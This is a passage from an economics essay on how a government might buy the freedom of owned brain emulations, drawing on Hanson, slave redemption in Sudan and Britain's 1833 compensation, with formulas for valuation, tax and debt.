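Owners would keep a large surplus if they could stop others from copying, or agree among themselves to copy less. Suppose there are a billion copies, the yearly wage is $100, and every extra hundred million copies lowers the wage by $9. The owners together collect a surplus of $90 billion a year. With 1.5 billion copies, the wage would be $55 and the surplus $67.5 billion. With two billion, the wage would be $10 and there would be no surplus. A single owner would stop at a billion copies, but competing owners would go on to two billion, because each gains from his own extra copies while the lower wage mostly hurts the other owners. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise decisions about copying to hold up the price of their work.

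A shortage of good scans could have a similar effect. Reason reports that Hanson expects about a thousand scanned people to supply all the copies. One scan is enough to fill a profession, however, so the price an owner can charge depends on how good the rival scans are. If the second-best engineer also costs $10 to run but does 80 per cent as much work, her owner can supply a full worker's output for $12.50. The owner of the best engineer has to charge slightly less than that, so his surplus is about $2.50. He could charge $100 only if the second-best engineer did a tenth as much work as the best.

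Patents and secrecy could keep rivals from offering the same worker. A patent lasts twenty years, and at 10 per cent interest a twenty-year surplus is worth 85 per cent as much as a permanent one. An owner who relies on secrecy runs the risk that a thief copies the file or a rival makes an equally good scan. If the chance of either is 20 per cent a year, he can roughly add it to the interest rate, so his price is $90 ÷ 0.30, or $300 instead of $900.

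A shortage of computers would keep wages up but do little for the emulations' owners. If owners copied files faster than factories built machines, the rent of a machine would rise until it used up the surplus, and the hardware's owners would get the gain. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI workers in general: if they multiply faster than other equipment, the equipment becomes scarce and wages fall, although better technology might keep wages up for a time. It expects land and energy to be the long-run limits. As in Domar's crowded country, wealth would move from the owners of workers to the owners of what the workers need, and a government could free the workers without buying the land or the machines.

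Surplus could also last because free emulations want to rest. Hanson points out in the io9 interview that an emulation who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a computer for the whole day, while a copy that works eight hours and then ends needs one for only a third as long. Suppose the computer costs $30 for the whole day and $10 for eight hours. If no free emulation would agree to end after work, the free wage could not fall below $30, and an owner who ended his copies every evening would make $20 on each. Hanson thinks the saving is so large that most emulations would choose the short life. If enough of the best workers did so, this surplus would disappear too, but it would come back if the law forbade the practice and some owners continued it in secret.

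### Hanson's warning about minimum wages

To keep emulations from earning almost nothing, a government might set a minimum wage or limit the number of copies. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* Hanson warns that this would make it more likely that someone enslaves them. If the legal wage is $100 a year and an emulation costs $10 a year, anyone who secretly copies a worker and forces it to work can make $90 a year. Finding the hidden copies could mean inspecting every object that might contain a computer. Hanson thinks it would be safer to let wages fall to near subsistence, because there would then be little to gain from stealing a worker.

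The warning applies more to hidden owners than to legal ones. If the law requires an owner to pay $100 to the emulation herself, he has no surplus, and owning her is worth nothing to him. But if the law only limits the number of copies or sets the price customers pay, the owner keeps the money, and a government that later wanted to buy him out would have to pay more because of its own rule.

Fines would partly deter people from hiding copies. If inspectors found one hidden copy in a hundred each year, a fine of $9,000 per copy would cancel a gain of $90. If the surplus were ten cents, a $10 fine would be enough. But a government would be unlikely to collect $9,000 a copy from someone running a million copies, and he could put his computers in a country that does not look for them. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage might need "draconian" enforcement and would put a jurisdiction at a disadvantage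 against its competitors.

His own remedy also has a drawback, since every free emulation would have to live on very little to make stealing one unprofitable. A government could instead let wages fall and support emulations from taxes on land and computers. This would keep the gain from owning a worker small, but people could make copies to claim the support.

### Whether ownership would end when it stopped paying

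When wages are near subsistence, a small difference in output between free and owned workers decides whether ownership is profitable. Domar worked out that an owner will prefer a free worker only if the free worker's extra output exceeds the extra wage. If an emulation costs $10 to run and the free wage is $100, a free emulation would have to produce over $90 more than an owned one. At a wage of $10.10, it would have to produce only eleven cents more, and a slight loss of goodwill among owned workers would cost the owner more than that. A reader of *The Future of Slavery*, commenting on Overcoming Bias, pointed out that if the surplus were a thousandth of the running cost, a monitoring program that cost another thousandth would use it up.

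Hanson's view that owning emulations would seldom be profitable rests partly on his reading of the history of slavery. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen corrects that reading on several points. He says that Hanson's figure for the South's slave population is too low, and that historians do not treat indentured service as a kind of slavery, as Hanson does.

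Hanson expects debt to replace ownership in most jobs, because a worker who owes money but is otherwise free has better reasons to work well. He suggested that American slavery might not have turned into debt because the South's credit markets worked badly, though he thought it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen answers that the credit markets were well developed and helped planters to buy slaves. The remaining explanation is that force was productive, and Econlib's entry has evidence for it. Nearly three-quarters of American slaves worked on plantations, which hardly ever ran on hired labour. Fogel and Engerman estimated that the gang system drove slaves to do in about 35 minutes what a free farmer did in an hour, although critics have disputed much of their work on the efficiency of slavery. The law also played a part, because by the Civil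 War seven slave states required the legislature's approval to free a slave, which prevented bargains that would have benefited both owner and slave.

If force also got more work out of emulations, ownership could spread even as its value fell. Suppose that owned copies do 5 per cent more work than free ones for the same running cost. Competing owners would cut their prices until owned copies just paid for themselves, and at those prices a free emulation could not cover her running cost. Most working emulations might then have owners, yet each would sell for almost nothing. A buyout would be cheap, but only a law could keep free workers from losing their jobs to owned ones again.

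Some owners also get something from ownership that a wage does not measure. Domar mentions people who kept slaves for prestige long after it had stopped being profitable. Hanson had dismissed stories of sex between masters and slaves as overrated, since white men fathered only 1 or 2 per cent of slave babies. Hansen replies that as many as 10 per cent of former slaves told Black interviewers that their father was white, and that even 1 or 2 per cent could mean that a fairly large share of owners had fathered a slave's child. A person who wants to hurt or control an emulation would pay for the power to do so whatever the market wage was, and no estimate of surplus would include the lowest price at which he would sell.

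### Compared with slave wealth

Totals in dollars depend on invented wages, so it is better to compare the value of owned workers with a year's output of the economy. Let s be the share of output that owners keep as surplus and g the yearly growth of output. Next year's surplus will be larger than this year's by a factor of 1 + g, and growth therefore offsets part of the interest rate:

total value ÷ yearly output = s ÷ (r − g)

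This works only if the interest rate is higher than the growth rate, since otherwise the sum has no limit. The surplus share, s, is the share of output paid in wages for owned emulations multiplied by the share of those wages that owners keep. At a wage of $100 and a running cost of $10, owners keep 90 per cent, so s is about 50 per cent if these wages make up 56 per cent of output. At a wage of $10.10 and the same running cost, owners keep about 1 per cent, and s could reach 1 per cent only if nearly all output went on such wages.

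| Case | Surplus share (s) | Value as a share of a year's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emulations, owners control copying | 50% | 1,000% |
| Emulations, wages 10 per cent above running cost | 5.5% | 110% |
| American slaves, 1860 | 3% | 60% |
| Emulations, owners compete freely | 1% | 20% |
| British colonial slaves, at the commissioners' prices | 0.6% | 11% |
| The British payment of £20 million | | 5% |

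The emulation rows all assume that r − g is 5 per cent. The surplus shares for slaves are calculated from the same 5 per cent and are not historical estimates. The American row uses Goldin's figure of $2.7 billion. Econlib's highest estimate, $3.7 billion, would raise the ratio to 84 per cent.

If owners controlled copying, their emulations would be worth ten years of output, about seventeen times the American ratio and two hundred times what Britain paid. With free competition, the total would be a third of the American ratio, though still four times the British payment. The middle case uses the guess that wages are 10 per cent above running cost, and assumes that somebody owns every emulation and that their wages make up 60 per cent of output. Workers living that close to subsistence would still be worth nearly twice as much, relative to output, as the slaves of 1860, so low wages might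 not make a buyout easy. The total would fall below the American ratio only if wages were less than about 5 per cent above running cost.

If r − g were 50 per cent instead of 5, every emulation figure in the table would shrink to a tenth. But a high interest rate doesn't by itself make a buyout cheap, because in a fast-growing economy g would be high too. The billion copies at 100 per cent interest came to $90 billion because their number stayed constant. If the number grew by 95 per cent a year and each copy still brought in $90, the owners' claim would be worth $1.8 trillion. This growth raises the value of the claim only if today's owners will also own the workers added later. American slaveholders owned their slaves' children, and the owner of an emulation would own all its later copies if the law let nobody else copy the file.

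Control over copying could be worth more than slaves ever were, even if it were insecure. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance each year that rivals break the owners' control and the surplus disappears. With s at 50 per cent, the value is 0.5 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20), or two years of output, more than three times the American ratio. Once rivals had broken that control, the same emulations doing the same work would be worth a few weeks of output at most.

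## Why a buyout must come with a ban on new owned copies

An owner who sells an emulation to the government may still have the file it came from. If the law lets him start another copy, the government could free every owned emulation in the country and have just as many to free the next year. Western charities had a similar problem in Sudan in the 1990s, when they bought people out of slavery while armed raiders were still capturing more.

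### Buying people free in Sudan

During the civil war that began in 1983, Sudan's government armed militias from the Baggara, a group of cattle-herding Arab tribes, and let them raid Dinka villages in the south. The raiders killed men, burned houses and took women and children north as slaves. From 1995 Christian Solidarity International (CSI), a charity based in Switzerland, paid middlemen to bring captives back, usually at $50 each and later at $33. By 2002 CSI claimed to have freed more than 64,000 people, according to Walsh's Irish Times investigation that year, *The great slave scam*.

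UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, suggested that the money encouraged more raids. The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger examined this possibility in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption*, the first chapter of *Buying Freedom* (2007), which Kwame Anthony Appiah and Martin Bunzl edited. They used ordinary supply and demand. Suppose that raiders sell N people a year, all to owners, and that the charities then push the price up by x per cent. Raiders capture e_s × x per cent more people, where e_s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which captures grow when the price rises by 1 per cent. Owners buy e_d × x per cent fewer, where e_d is the elasticity of their demand. Everyone the charities buy must come from one of these two changes:

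people bought free = N × (e_s + e_d) × x ÷ 100

Only the drop in owners' purchases, N × e_d × x ÷ 100, reduces the number of people in slavery. Dividing it by the total gives the good that each purchase does:

fall in the number held, per person bought free = e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d)

The remaining fraction, e_s ÷ (e_s + e_d), is the number of people whom raiders capture because of the purchase.

| Supply of captives | Fewer people held, per 100 bought free | Extra people captured |
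| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot grow | 100 | 0 |
| As elastic as owners' demand | 50 | 50 |
| Three times as elastic | 25 | 75 |
| 99 times as elastic | 1 | 99 |

An example in a textbook by the economists Cowen and Tabarrok matches the third row. Charities buy 1,600 people, which doubles the price from $15 to $30. Owners buy 600 people instead of 1,000, but raiders capture 2,200 instead of 1,000. The textbook also illustrates the extreme case with gun buybacks. Police in Washington bought over 6,000 guns in 1999 and 2000, but cheap guns could come from anywhere in the country, so the purchases would hardly have moved the price or reduced the number on the streets. When Oakland held a buyback, dealers drove there from Reno and sold the police more than 50 low-quality guns.

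The philosopher Martin Bunzl took some comfort from Karlan and Krueger's result that buying ten people free leads raiders to enslave at most ten others, and probably fewer. However, he noted that this reasoning treats enslaving two people for six months each as no worse than enslaving one person for a year. In Sudan the worst violence often came at capture, so someone a charity bought back a month later had already suffered much of the harm.

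*Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton 2004) drops the assumption that sellers find buyers at once. In its model, charities make raiding more profitable even if the price stays the same, because raiders wait less time for a sale. The number of people sold to owners still falls, because each further capture costs raiders more. So the steady $50 price in Sudan, which defenders of redemption cited as a good sign, did not show that the payments were harmless. A holder won't sell a slave for less than the slave's work is worth to him, but a raider who has not yet found a buyer will. A charity that pays only the going price therefore frees new captives and nobody who is already at work.

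### What the payments did in practice

Nobody has measured the effect of redemption on raiding. Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) explains that nobody had kept systematic records of how many people the raiders took. CSI pointed out that raids had fallen since 1998 while it was buying more people, but the fall could have had other causes. In 1999 the southern rebels, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), began giving automatic weapons to young Dinka men who guarded cattle, which made raiding more dangerous. Rogers and Swinnerton think there is no evidence that would settle the question. The price evidence is also mixed. Some families told Human Rights Watch that foreigners had made it more expensive to buy back their own relatives, but others welcomed the help.

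The evidence of fraud is stronger. Walsh interviewed Mario Riva, an Italian missionary who spoke Dinka and had come across a CSI purchase in the late 1990s. Riva recognised some of the "slaves" as his own parishioners. When the charity's representative asked whether people had been captives, Riva heard the interpreter ask them whether they had suffered in the war. An SPLA commander wrote that his relative, an army captain, several times had to pose as an Arab trader and sell free children to CSI. The rebels' own spokesman told Walsh, "The racket is there, right from the top."

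CSI denied that anyone had cheated it. In the Middle East Forum's *Chattel Slavery in Sudan*, the historian Daniel Pipes wrote that critics had "yet to identify a single false slave" connected with the charity. Riva's account is hard to reconcile with that claim, although he gave no names. Slavery was real, and Walsh accepts that some of the people CSI bought were slaves. But CSI did not check the people it bought against any list of the missing, so it could not tell how many were slaves. A private project was compiling such a list in 2002.

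The American Anti-Slavery Group's *Slavery Report* says raids are believed to have stopped by 2002. It credits CSI, the group's ally, with freeing about 160,000 people between 1995 and 2025. If raids had stopped by 2002, the purchases after that belong in the first row of the table because no one was capturing replacements, though those purchases would still have been open to fraud.

### Replacing a freed copy

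Owned emulations would be close to the bottom row. Each further captive costs a raider more, because he has to ride farther or attack better-defended villages. An owner of emulations only has to copy a file and rent another computer, so he could replace any he sold the same afternoon. Unless computers run short, the millionth copy costs about as much as the first. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should you buy freedom for slaves?*, an economist objected to a journalist's purchase of two enslaved people partly because owners presumably keep the most profitable number and would replace any they sell.

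The formula assumes that freed people leave the market, as those freed in Sudan did by going home. Freed emulations would probably stay and compete with their replacements. Suppose the single owner has a billion copies, each earning a wage of $100 a year and costing $10 a year to run. The government buys them all at $900 each, and they go on doing the same jobs. The owner still has the file, so he starts 500 million more copies. This lowers the wage to $55 and earns him $22.5 billion a year, the most he can make. The government has spent $900 billion, the freed workers' wages have fallen by almost half, and the owner still has half as many emulations as before.

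If wages were already close to the cost of running a worker, and freed workers kept their jobs, owners could not profitably add new copies. But owners could use new copies to fill any job that a freed worker left, and if free workers wanted evenings off, owners could offer copies that never stopped working.

### Copying in order to be paid

Announcing a buyout would also encourage owners to make more copies. Suppose the government says it will pay $900 for every owned emulation in a year's time. If storing a copy until then costs $1, an owner can spend $1 million on a million extra copies and collect $900 million, even if the copies never do any work. Any payment above the cost of a copy has this effect, and a payment below that cost would be far too low to compensate an owner whose existing copies earn a good surplus. The government would also have to spend $10 a year supporting each extra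 copy after freeing it.

Slaveholders could rarely add workers quickly to collect more compensation, because raising a child took years. The exception was in a small territory next to a larger slave market, where owners could bring people in. Thousands of people were enslaved in Maryland and Virginia within a day's ride of Washington, D.C., so the District's emancipation Act of 1862 rejected claims for anyone brought in after it became law.

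An emulation buyout could also set a cut-off date for compensation, but it would have to fall before the announcement. Lincoln's proposed amendment of December 1862, for example, would have paid states for the slaves they had in 1860. Even a date shortly before the announcement may be too late, because owners would start copying as soon as a bill looked likely to pass. Proving when a copy was made is also hard, since an owner can change the date on a file. The government would need evidence that owners could not fake later, such as the previous year's bills for computing and electricity.

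A register would provide better evidence. Owners would declare every copy, its source and the computer it ran on, and the registrar would keep a code calculated from the file. The code would identify the copy only as it was when registered, because an emulation changes as soon as it runs. Owners who expected compensation would register as many copies as they could, so a register is most reliable if it starts for some other purpose, such as safety inspection or tax.

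Another remedy is to pay for each person scanned, regardless of the number of copies. If about a thousand people supplied all the copies, as Hanson expects, and each good scan had cost £50 million, the total would be £50 billion. Owners would gain nothing by making extra copies, and they wouldn't profit from making scans just for the payment unless the government paid more than the scans cost. But they would receive as much for a scan that nobody used as for one that staffed a whole profession. If ten companies held copies of the same engineer, the government would also have to divide the payment between them, and dividing it by the number of copies would again reward companies for making more.

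The government could instead set aside a fixed fund and share it among claimants, as Britain did with its twenty million pounds. This limits what the government pays, but each owner still gains by claiming more. Suppose that ten owners, with a million copies each, share a fund of $10 billion. Each is due $1 billion. If one of them doubles his copies, he gets two-elevenths of the fund, or $1.82 billion, and the others get $0.91 billion each. The gain from one more copy is

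(fund ÷ all copies) × (1 − the owner's share of the copies)

An owner will keep copying until the gain from one more copy falls to the $1 it costs. If all ten do this, each ends up with 900 million copies. Together they have spent $9 billion competing for $10 billion, and the government has nine billion emulations to look after instead of ten million. British slaveholders could inflate their claims only by exaggerating a servant's rank, because they could not produce more servants.

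Unlike payment at a fixed rate per copy, a fixed fund gives owners a reason to report each other's false claims. So it would work best alongside a register and an early cut-off date, which would leave owners little to gain from copying.

### What Britain had already done

By 1833 Britain had spent 26 years closing off the supply of slaves, though not to prepare for a buyout. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and ships could not lawfully land slaves in a British colony after 1 March 1808. In 1811 it made slave trading a crime punishable by transportation, usually to Australia. Planters could still buy smuggled Africans and pass them off as locally born, so abolitionists pressed for registers of slaves. Trinidad had one from 1812, other colonies followed over the next few years, and in 1819 Parliament set up a central registry in London. After that, nobody could lawfully buy an unregistered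 slave or accept one as security for a loan.

These laws largely solved both problems. A planter who took the compensation could not import replacements, and the 1833 Act made it illegal to hold any. The prospect of compensation also could not increase the total count. Buying from a neighbour beforehand only changed who received the money, and the commissioners accepted claims only for people on the register. Deaths exceeded births in most sugar colonies, so the slave population of the British Caribbean fell from roughly 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834.

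The system worked badly in Mauritius, which Britain captured from France in 1810. Historians think smugglers brought in tens of thousands of people after that, and the early registers were unreliable. The British government therefore probably paid Mauritian owners, at nearly £31 a head, for many people who had been brought to the island illegally.

A government that wanted to free emulations could not wait 26 years between the ban and the buyout, since owners could make a billion copies in the meantime. It would have to ban new owned copies no later than it announced the buyout, and pay only for copies it could trace to a date before the ban.

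The ban should not stop free emulations from copying themselves. A ban on all copying would keep wages high, so a government that paid the market price for owned copies would pay more because of a shortage it had created. If free emulations could keep copying themselves, they would compete with the owned copies, wages would fall, and the buyout would be much cheaper.

### What to count

When British officials counted slaves, a person was one person, whatever work he did. With emulations, the answer would depend on the method. Suppose that four companies own emulations:

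| Company | Files on its computers at midnight | Copies running at noon | Years of experience in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 copies at human speed, without a break | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 copies at ten times human speed, without a break | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 copies at human speed, with 990 in storage | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 new copies every morning, deleted after eight hours | 1 | 1,000 | 333 |

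If compensation were based on the number of files, the company with 990 stored copies would receive as much as the one that keeps a thousand at work. If it were based on the number of copies running at noon, the company with the fast copies would receive a tenth as much as the one with a thousand at work, although its copies do as much work in a year. The last column gives the total time that the copies lived through, which depends on how many were running, for how long and how fast. This total follows the owner's surplus most closely, because customers pay for work and running costs rise with speed.

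The government could work out this total from a past year's computing records. The year would have to end before owners expected a buyout, or they could run idle copies to raise the total. If adding a year of experience cost $10 and earned $900 in compensation, owners would do it on a huge scale.

The measure suits payment but should not decide whom to free. It assigns no value to the 990 stored copies, yet anyone who starts one has a worker. The government would have to free those copies too, or their owner could sell the ten running copies and later start the rest. If the government started all 990, though, it would have that many more people to support, many of them nearly identical. It could instead give each file to the emulation it came from and let her decide whether anyone ever runs it.

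Temporary copies raise a harder problem. If payment depends only on past running time, an owner gets the same money whether or not his copies still exist on the day they become free. He might delete them beforehand to avoid handing over what they know. The government would have to forbid deletion from the day of the announcement and withhold payment until the owner had handed over every copy that was running on that day.

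## Whether a buyout of emulations could be financed and accepted

A government that had counted the emulations and banned new ones would still have to raise the money for a buyout, which could cost as much as ten years of the country's output. It would also have to get the emulation files from their owners, persuade voters to pay, and keep the business from moving to countries where owning emulations was still legal.

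### The tax that full compensation needs

Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, output grows by 5 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Owners of emulations keep half of output as surplus. By the formula s ÷ (r − g), their emulations are worth ten years of output, or $1,000 billion. The government buys them all with bonds worth that amount.

In the first year the government owes $100 billion in interest, as much as the whole country produces. It does not need to collect all of that in tax, because output will be 5 per cent larger the next year and the debt can also grow by 5 per cent without rising relative to output. The government borrows another $50 billion and raises $50 billion in tax.

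That tax takes half of output, exactly the share that owners used to keep, and the same happens with other numbers. To hold a debt steady against output, a government has to raise (r − g) times the debt each year. The debt is s ÷ (r − g) times output, so (r − g) cancels:

yearly tax ÷ yearly output = (r − g) × s ÷ (r − g) = s

The former owners are no worse off. Each year before the buyout, they received $50 billion in surplus and their emulations gained $50 billion in value. Now they receive $100 billion a year in interest and lend half of it back to the government, which leaves them the same $50 billion to spend. Everyone else, taken together, has the same income as before. The freed workers can now refuse a job, leave an employer and stop anyone from copying or deleting them.

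Whether the freed workers also gain money depends on who pays the tax that funds the buyout. If only they pay, a worker who earns $100 and costs $10 to run pays $90 in tax and lives on the $10 her owner used to spend on her. Russia's peasants were in a similar position after 1861. If everyone pays, the freed workers gain at the expense of people who never owned anybody.

| Case | Debt at full value, in years of output | Yearly tax at full value | Yearly tax at 44 per cent |
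| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners control copying | 10 | 50% of output | 22% |
| Wages 10 per cent above running cost | 1.1 | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Owners compete freely | 0.2 | 1% | 0.4% |

The last column uses the fraction of assessed value that British owners received in cash. At that rate the former owners keep 44 per cent of their old income, and the rest goes to the freed workers or to other taxpayers. But British owners also received four years of apprentice labour, worth about another 26 per cent of assessed value. A government that matched the whole British settlement in money would pay 70 per cent of full value, which in the top row would take a tax of 35 per cent of output. Rich countries now collect about a third of output in tax for all purposes.

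### When interest is low or wages fall

This result assumes that owners and governments face the same interest rate, and that this rate is higher than the growth rate. If the interest rate stayed below the growth rate forever, the present value of the surplus would be infinite, and no sum could fully compensate owners. Since nobody pays an infinite price, buyers must either expect growth to slow or the surplus to end, or demand a higher return to cover the risk.

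Governments can usually borrow for less than that. Goldin's plan for buying out American slaveholders relied on this, since owners earned about 10 per cent on slaves and she thought they would accept 6 per cent on bonds. For emulations, the gap between the owners' return and the government's borrowing rate could be wider. In the earlier example where rivals have a 20 per cent chance each year of breaking the owners' control over copying, the emulations are worth two years of output. Suppose the government borrows that sum at 4 per cent while the economy grows at 5 per cent. Interest comes to 8 per cent of output a year, but the debt can grow by 10 per cent of output a year without rising relative to output, so the government would not need any new tax.

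Most of this apparent saving arises because taxpayers would take over a risk that the owners used to bear. If the owners had a 20 per cent chance of losing control each year, their control and the surplus it brings would last about five years on average. The government would still owe a debt of two years' output after that. If the interest rate rose to 8 per cent, holding the debt steady would take a tax of 6 per cent of output. A government could avoid taking on the risk by issuing bonds that pay interest only while emulations' wages stay above their running cost, but investors would want a higher return on such bonds, and most of the saving would disappear.

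The buyout could bring wages down. Suppose a single owner has a billion copies, each earning $100 a year and costing $10 to run. The government pays him $900 billion, which costs it $90 billion a year at 10 per cent interest. The freed workers can now copy themselves, and they do so until there are two billion of them and the wage has fallen to $10. That wage only covers their running costs, so the government cannot tax them to pay the interest.

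The surplus has gone to their customers. The original billion workers now cost $90 billion a year less to hire, and by the usual calculation customers gain another $45 billion from the extra billion, whom they would not have hired at the old price. That total of $135 billion a year is easily enough to cover the interest, but collecting it is harder. A tax of $45 on each emulation hired would cut their number to 1.5 billion and raise $67.5 billion. Only a tax of $90 would raise the full $90 billion, and it would return the price of a worker to the monopolist's $100 and the number hired to one billion. To keep the gain, the government would have to tax something other than the emulations' work.

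### Public debt

Borrowing only postpones the tax. It worked well for Britain because £20 million was small compared with the national debt, which was already about two years of output. If a buyout required a debt of ten years' output, only the owners would have that much to lend, so the government would have to give them the bonds directly, as France and Russia did. The owners would then depend on future taxpayers' willingness to pay, and they would know that Haiti had stopped paying within a few years. If competition had already made emulations cheap, the government could borrow the money in the ordinary way.

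### Taxes on hardware and land

Governments now get most of their revenue from taxing earnings and spending. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe this reliance as the main lesson of tax theory for present economies, and ask how it would change as AI transforms them. Restrepo (2025) gives a reason to expect a large change. In his model of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all economically valuable work), wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. He is writing about AI in general, but the same reasoning applies to emulations because they are workers whom computers can run. Most income would go to the owners of computers, energy and land.

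Land is better to tax than computers because nobody can move it or make less of it. The owner of an existing machine cannot avoid a tax on it, but if the tax also covers new machines, manufacturers will build fewer until rents have risen enough to cover the tax. If a 20 per cent tax raised an emulation's running cost from $10 to $12, free emulations would have to earn $12 or stop working, and their customers would pay the tax.

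If the owners of the emulations also own the data centres, a tax on the machines would take back part of their compensation. Voters might like this, and a government could announce full payment while paying less on balance. Well-advised owners, however, would count only what they kept after the tax.

People might also stop enforcing such taxes once most people's work was no longer needed. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* suggests that this fear may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many old, disabled and destitute people, and a rich citizen who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers. It also grants that people may want a stronger guarantee. But in a buyout the money would go to the rich, so the habit of supporting people in need would not help to keep the payments going.

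Freed workers would need computing to run on, which adds to the cost of a buyout. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own their weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computing they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take either away. If a government promised the same to emulations, it would have to provide each of them with $10 of computing a year for ever, which costs $100 at 10 per cent interest. That is a modest addition to a price of $900. But if competition has cut the price of a copy to $1, guaranteeing her computing costs a hundred times as much as buying her freedom. Without that guarantee, she could end up renting computing from someone who can switch her off when she misses a payment.

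### A fixed term of further labour

A government could free emulations after a set number of years, as Britain tried to do with apprenticeship. The factor that priced a worker with n years left, 1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ, also gives the share of an emulation's price that n years of steady surplus are worth. With r at 10 per cent, six years of labour are worth 44 per cent of the price, which happens to be the fraction that Britain paid in cash. If the surplus grows by 5 per cent a year, six years are worth only 24 per cent, because more of the value lies in later years, and reaching 44 per cent would take more than twelve years. No fixed term would fully compensate the owner.

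The length of a term of service is ambiguous for emulations because they can run at different speeds. In a term of six calendar years, an emulation running at ten times human speed would live through sixty years of work, and at a thousand times she would live through six thousand. Her owner would have a strong incentive to run her as fast as his computers allowed. If the law instead counted subjective time, an emulation at ten times human speed would finish six years in about seven months, and her owner would get the same amount of work as from a slower copy, only sooner. But he could also pause her after five years, store her for thirty, and restart her when he needed her. A law would therefore have to free her after six subjective years or six calendar years, whichever came first.

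The law would also have to say how many copies owed the term of service. If an owner could start another thousand copies on the last day, each with six years to serve, the owner could keep an unfree workforce indefinitely.

Slaveholders often got less labour than the law had promised them, because the workers rebelled or abolitionists made the system too hard to run. An owner of emulations could count on the full term, because he would control the computer his workers ran on and could stop them at the first sign of resistance. Their labour would therefore be worth more to him than apprenticeship was to a planter. The arrangement would also be more dangerous for them, since the six years could pass with nobody outside observing the workers. The strongest objection to this method is still that the workers' own labour compensates the owner for freeing them.

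### A share of the freed workers' earnings

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. The paper concerns AI systems with goals of their own, not emulations, and its argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. One objection is that companies would have no reason to build an AI that could leave. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of their companion article, answers that labs could still be paid for their work, "possibly by being granted a share of their creations' earnings", but does not name a percentage.

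In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib said that an AI might owe its creator 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until the investors had made a hundred times their money. He thought the AI would prefer this to never existing. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the payment would be a tax on every deal the AI made, though he added that a tax which ended at the cap might be harmless in the long run. Salib agreed that it would prevent a few deals. He took the idea of a cap from OpenAI, which had limited its investors' returns, and said the limit did not seem to have deterred anyone. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, which suggests that investors did mind it.

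For emulations, whether such a share is adequate depends on what it is meant to pay for. As compensation for ownership it is small, because one-fifth of a $100 wage is $20, or 22 per cent of the $90 the owner used to keep. The share would have to be 90 per cent of the wage to replace the full $90.

It works better as repayment of costs. Suppose a company spent £50 million on the scan of an engineer, and a thousand free copies of her each earn £30,000 a year. A fifth of their earnings is £6 million a year, so the company recovers its money in a little over eight years. The hundredfold cap would be far too generous, because it would let the company collect £5 billion, which a thousand copies would take more than 800 years to pay. A million copies could pay it in ten months at the same wage, but wages would probably fall with that many copies at work.

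When competition pushes the annual wage down to $10.10, a worker who costs $10 a year to run can't pay a one-fifth share, which is $2.02. Her wage would have to rise to $12.50 to cover both, and emulations whose makers had already reached their cap would undercut her. Charging the share only on her earnings above her running cost would solve that problem, but it would bring in only two cents a year from her.

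| Way to pay | Who pays | Most it could give an owner (wage $100, running cost $10) | If the wage falls to $10.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public debt | Later taxpayers | Full value | The debt remains |
| Taxes on hardware and land | Owners of land and machines, and customers | Full value, if the taxes raise enough | The tax base survives |
| Six more years of labour | The workers | 44% | Worth about 44 cents |
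| A fifth of earnings | The workers | 22% | The workers cannot pay |

Debt serviced by a land tax looks best for a large payment, because the tax base would survive a collapse in wages and the freed workers would not have to pay. A share of the freed workers' earnings would suit the smaller purpose of repaying makers who had not yet recovered their costs, provided the government counted only earnings above running costs and capped the total near what the makers had spent.

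### What owners would accept

An owner who is sure of keeping his emulations will want their full value. If he thinks there is a chance p that refusing an offer will leave him with nothing, he should accept less:

lowest acceptable price = (1 − p) × full value

British slaveholders received about 70 per cent of full value in cash and labour together. By this rule an owner should have accepted if he put the chance of getting nothing above 30 per cent, and after the election of 1832 many owners could reasonably have thought it was that high. Lincoln offered the border states $400 a slave, about 59 per cent of the average price in 1860. An owner who refused that for purely financial reasons must have put the chance of losing everything below 41 per cent, though he did lose everything within four years. The 41 per cent figure is rougher than the British one, because the offer was refused by congressmen,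 most of whose voters owned no slaves.

Owners of emulations would probably disagree about future growth much more than slaveholders did. Slaveholders could be optimistic too, but the number of American slaves grew by only about 2 per cent a year. Suppose that owners of emulations keep half of output as surplus and discount at 10 per cent. An owner who expects the economy to grow at 5 per cent a year will value the emulations at ten times their current annual output, and one who expects 8 per cent will value them at 25 times. The market price is only what the most recent buyer and seller agreed on, and owners who haven't sold at that price may think their emulations are worth far more. A government that tried to buy every emulation from willing sellers would have to pay extremely high prices for the last ones, so it would have to set a price and compel the remaining owners to sell, as Parliament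 did.

Some owners would want things not counted in the surplus. A company's emulations know its plans and could take them to a competitor once freed, so the owner might also ask them to keep the plans secret for several years. Others would hold out because they enjoyed having power over their emulations, and money might not persuade them.

Owners would also worry about claims from the workers. A worker who had produced a surplus of $90 a year for ten years would be owed $900 before interest, which is what the government would pay for her at a 10 per cent discount rate. She could sue with computer records as proof, and the government's full payment to her owner could end up going to her. Owners would therefore ask for immunity from such claims as part of any deal, and at these prices the immunity would be worth as much as the payment. Few British slaveholders had to think about this, because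 freed people had no practical way to sue for past wages.

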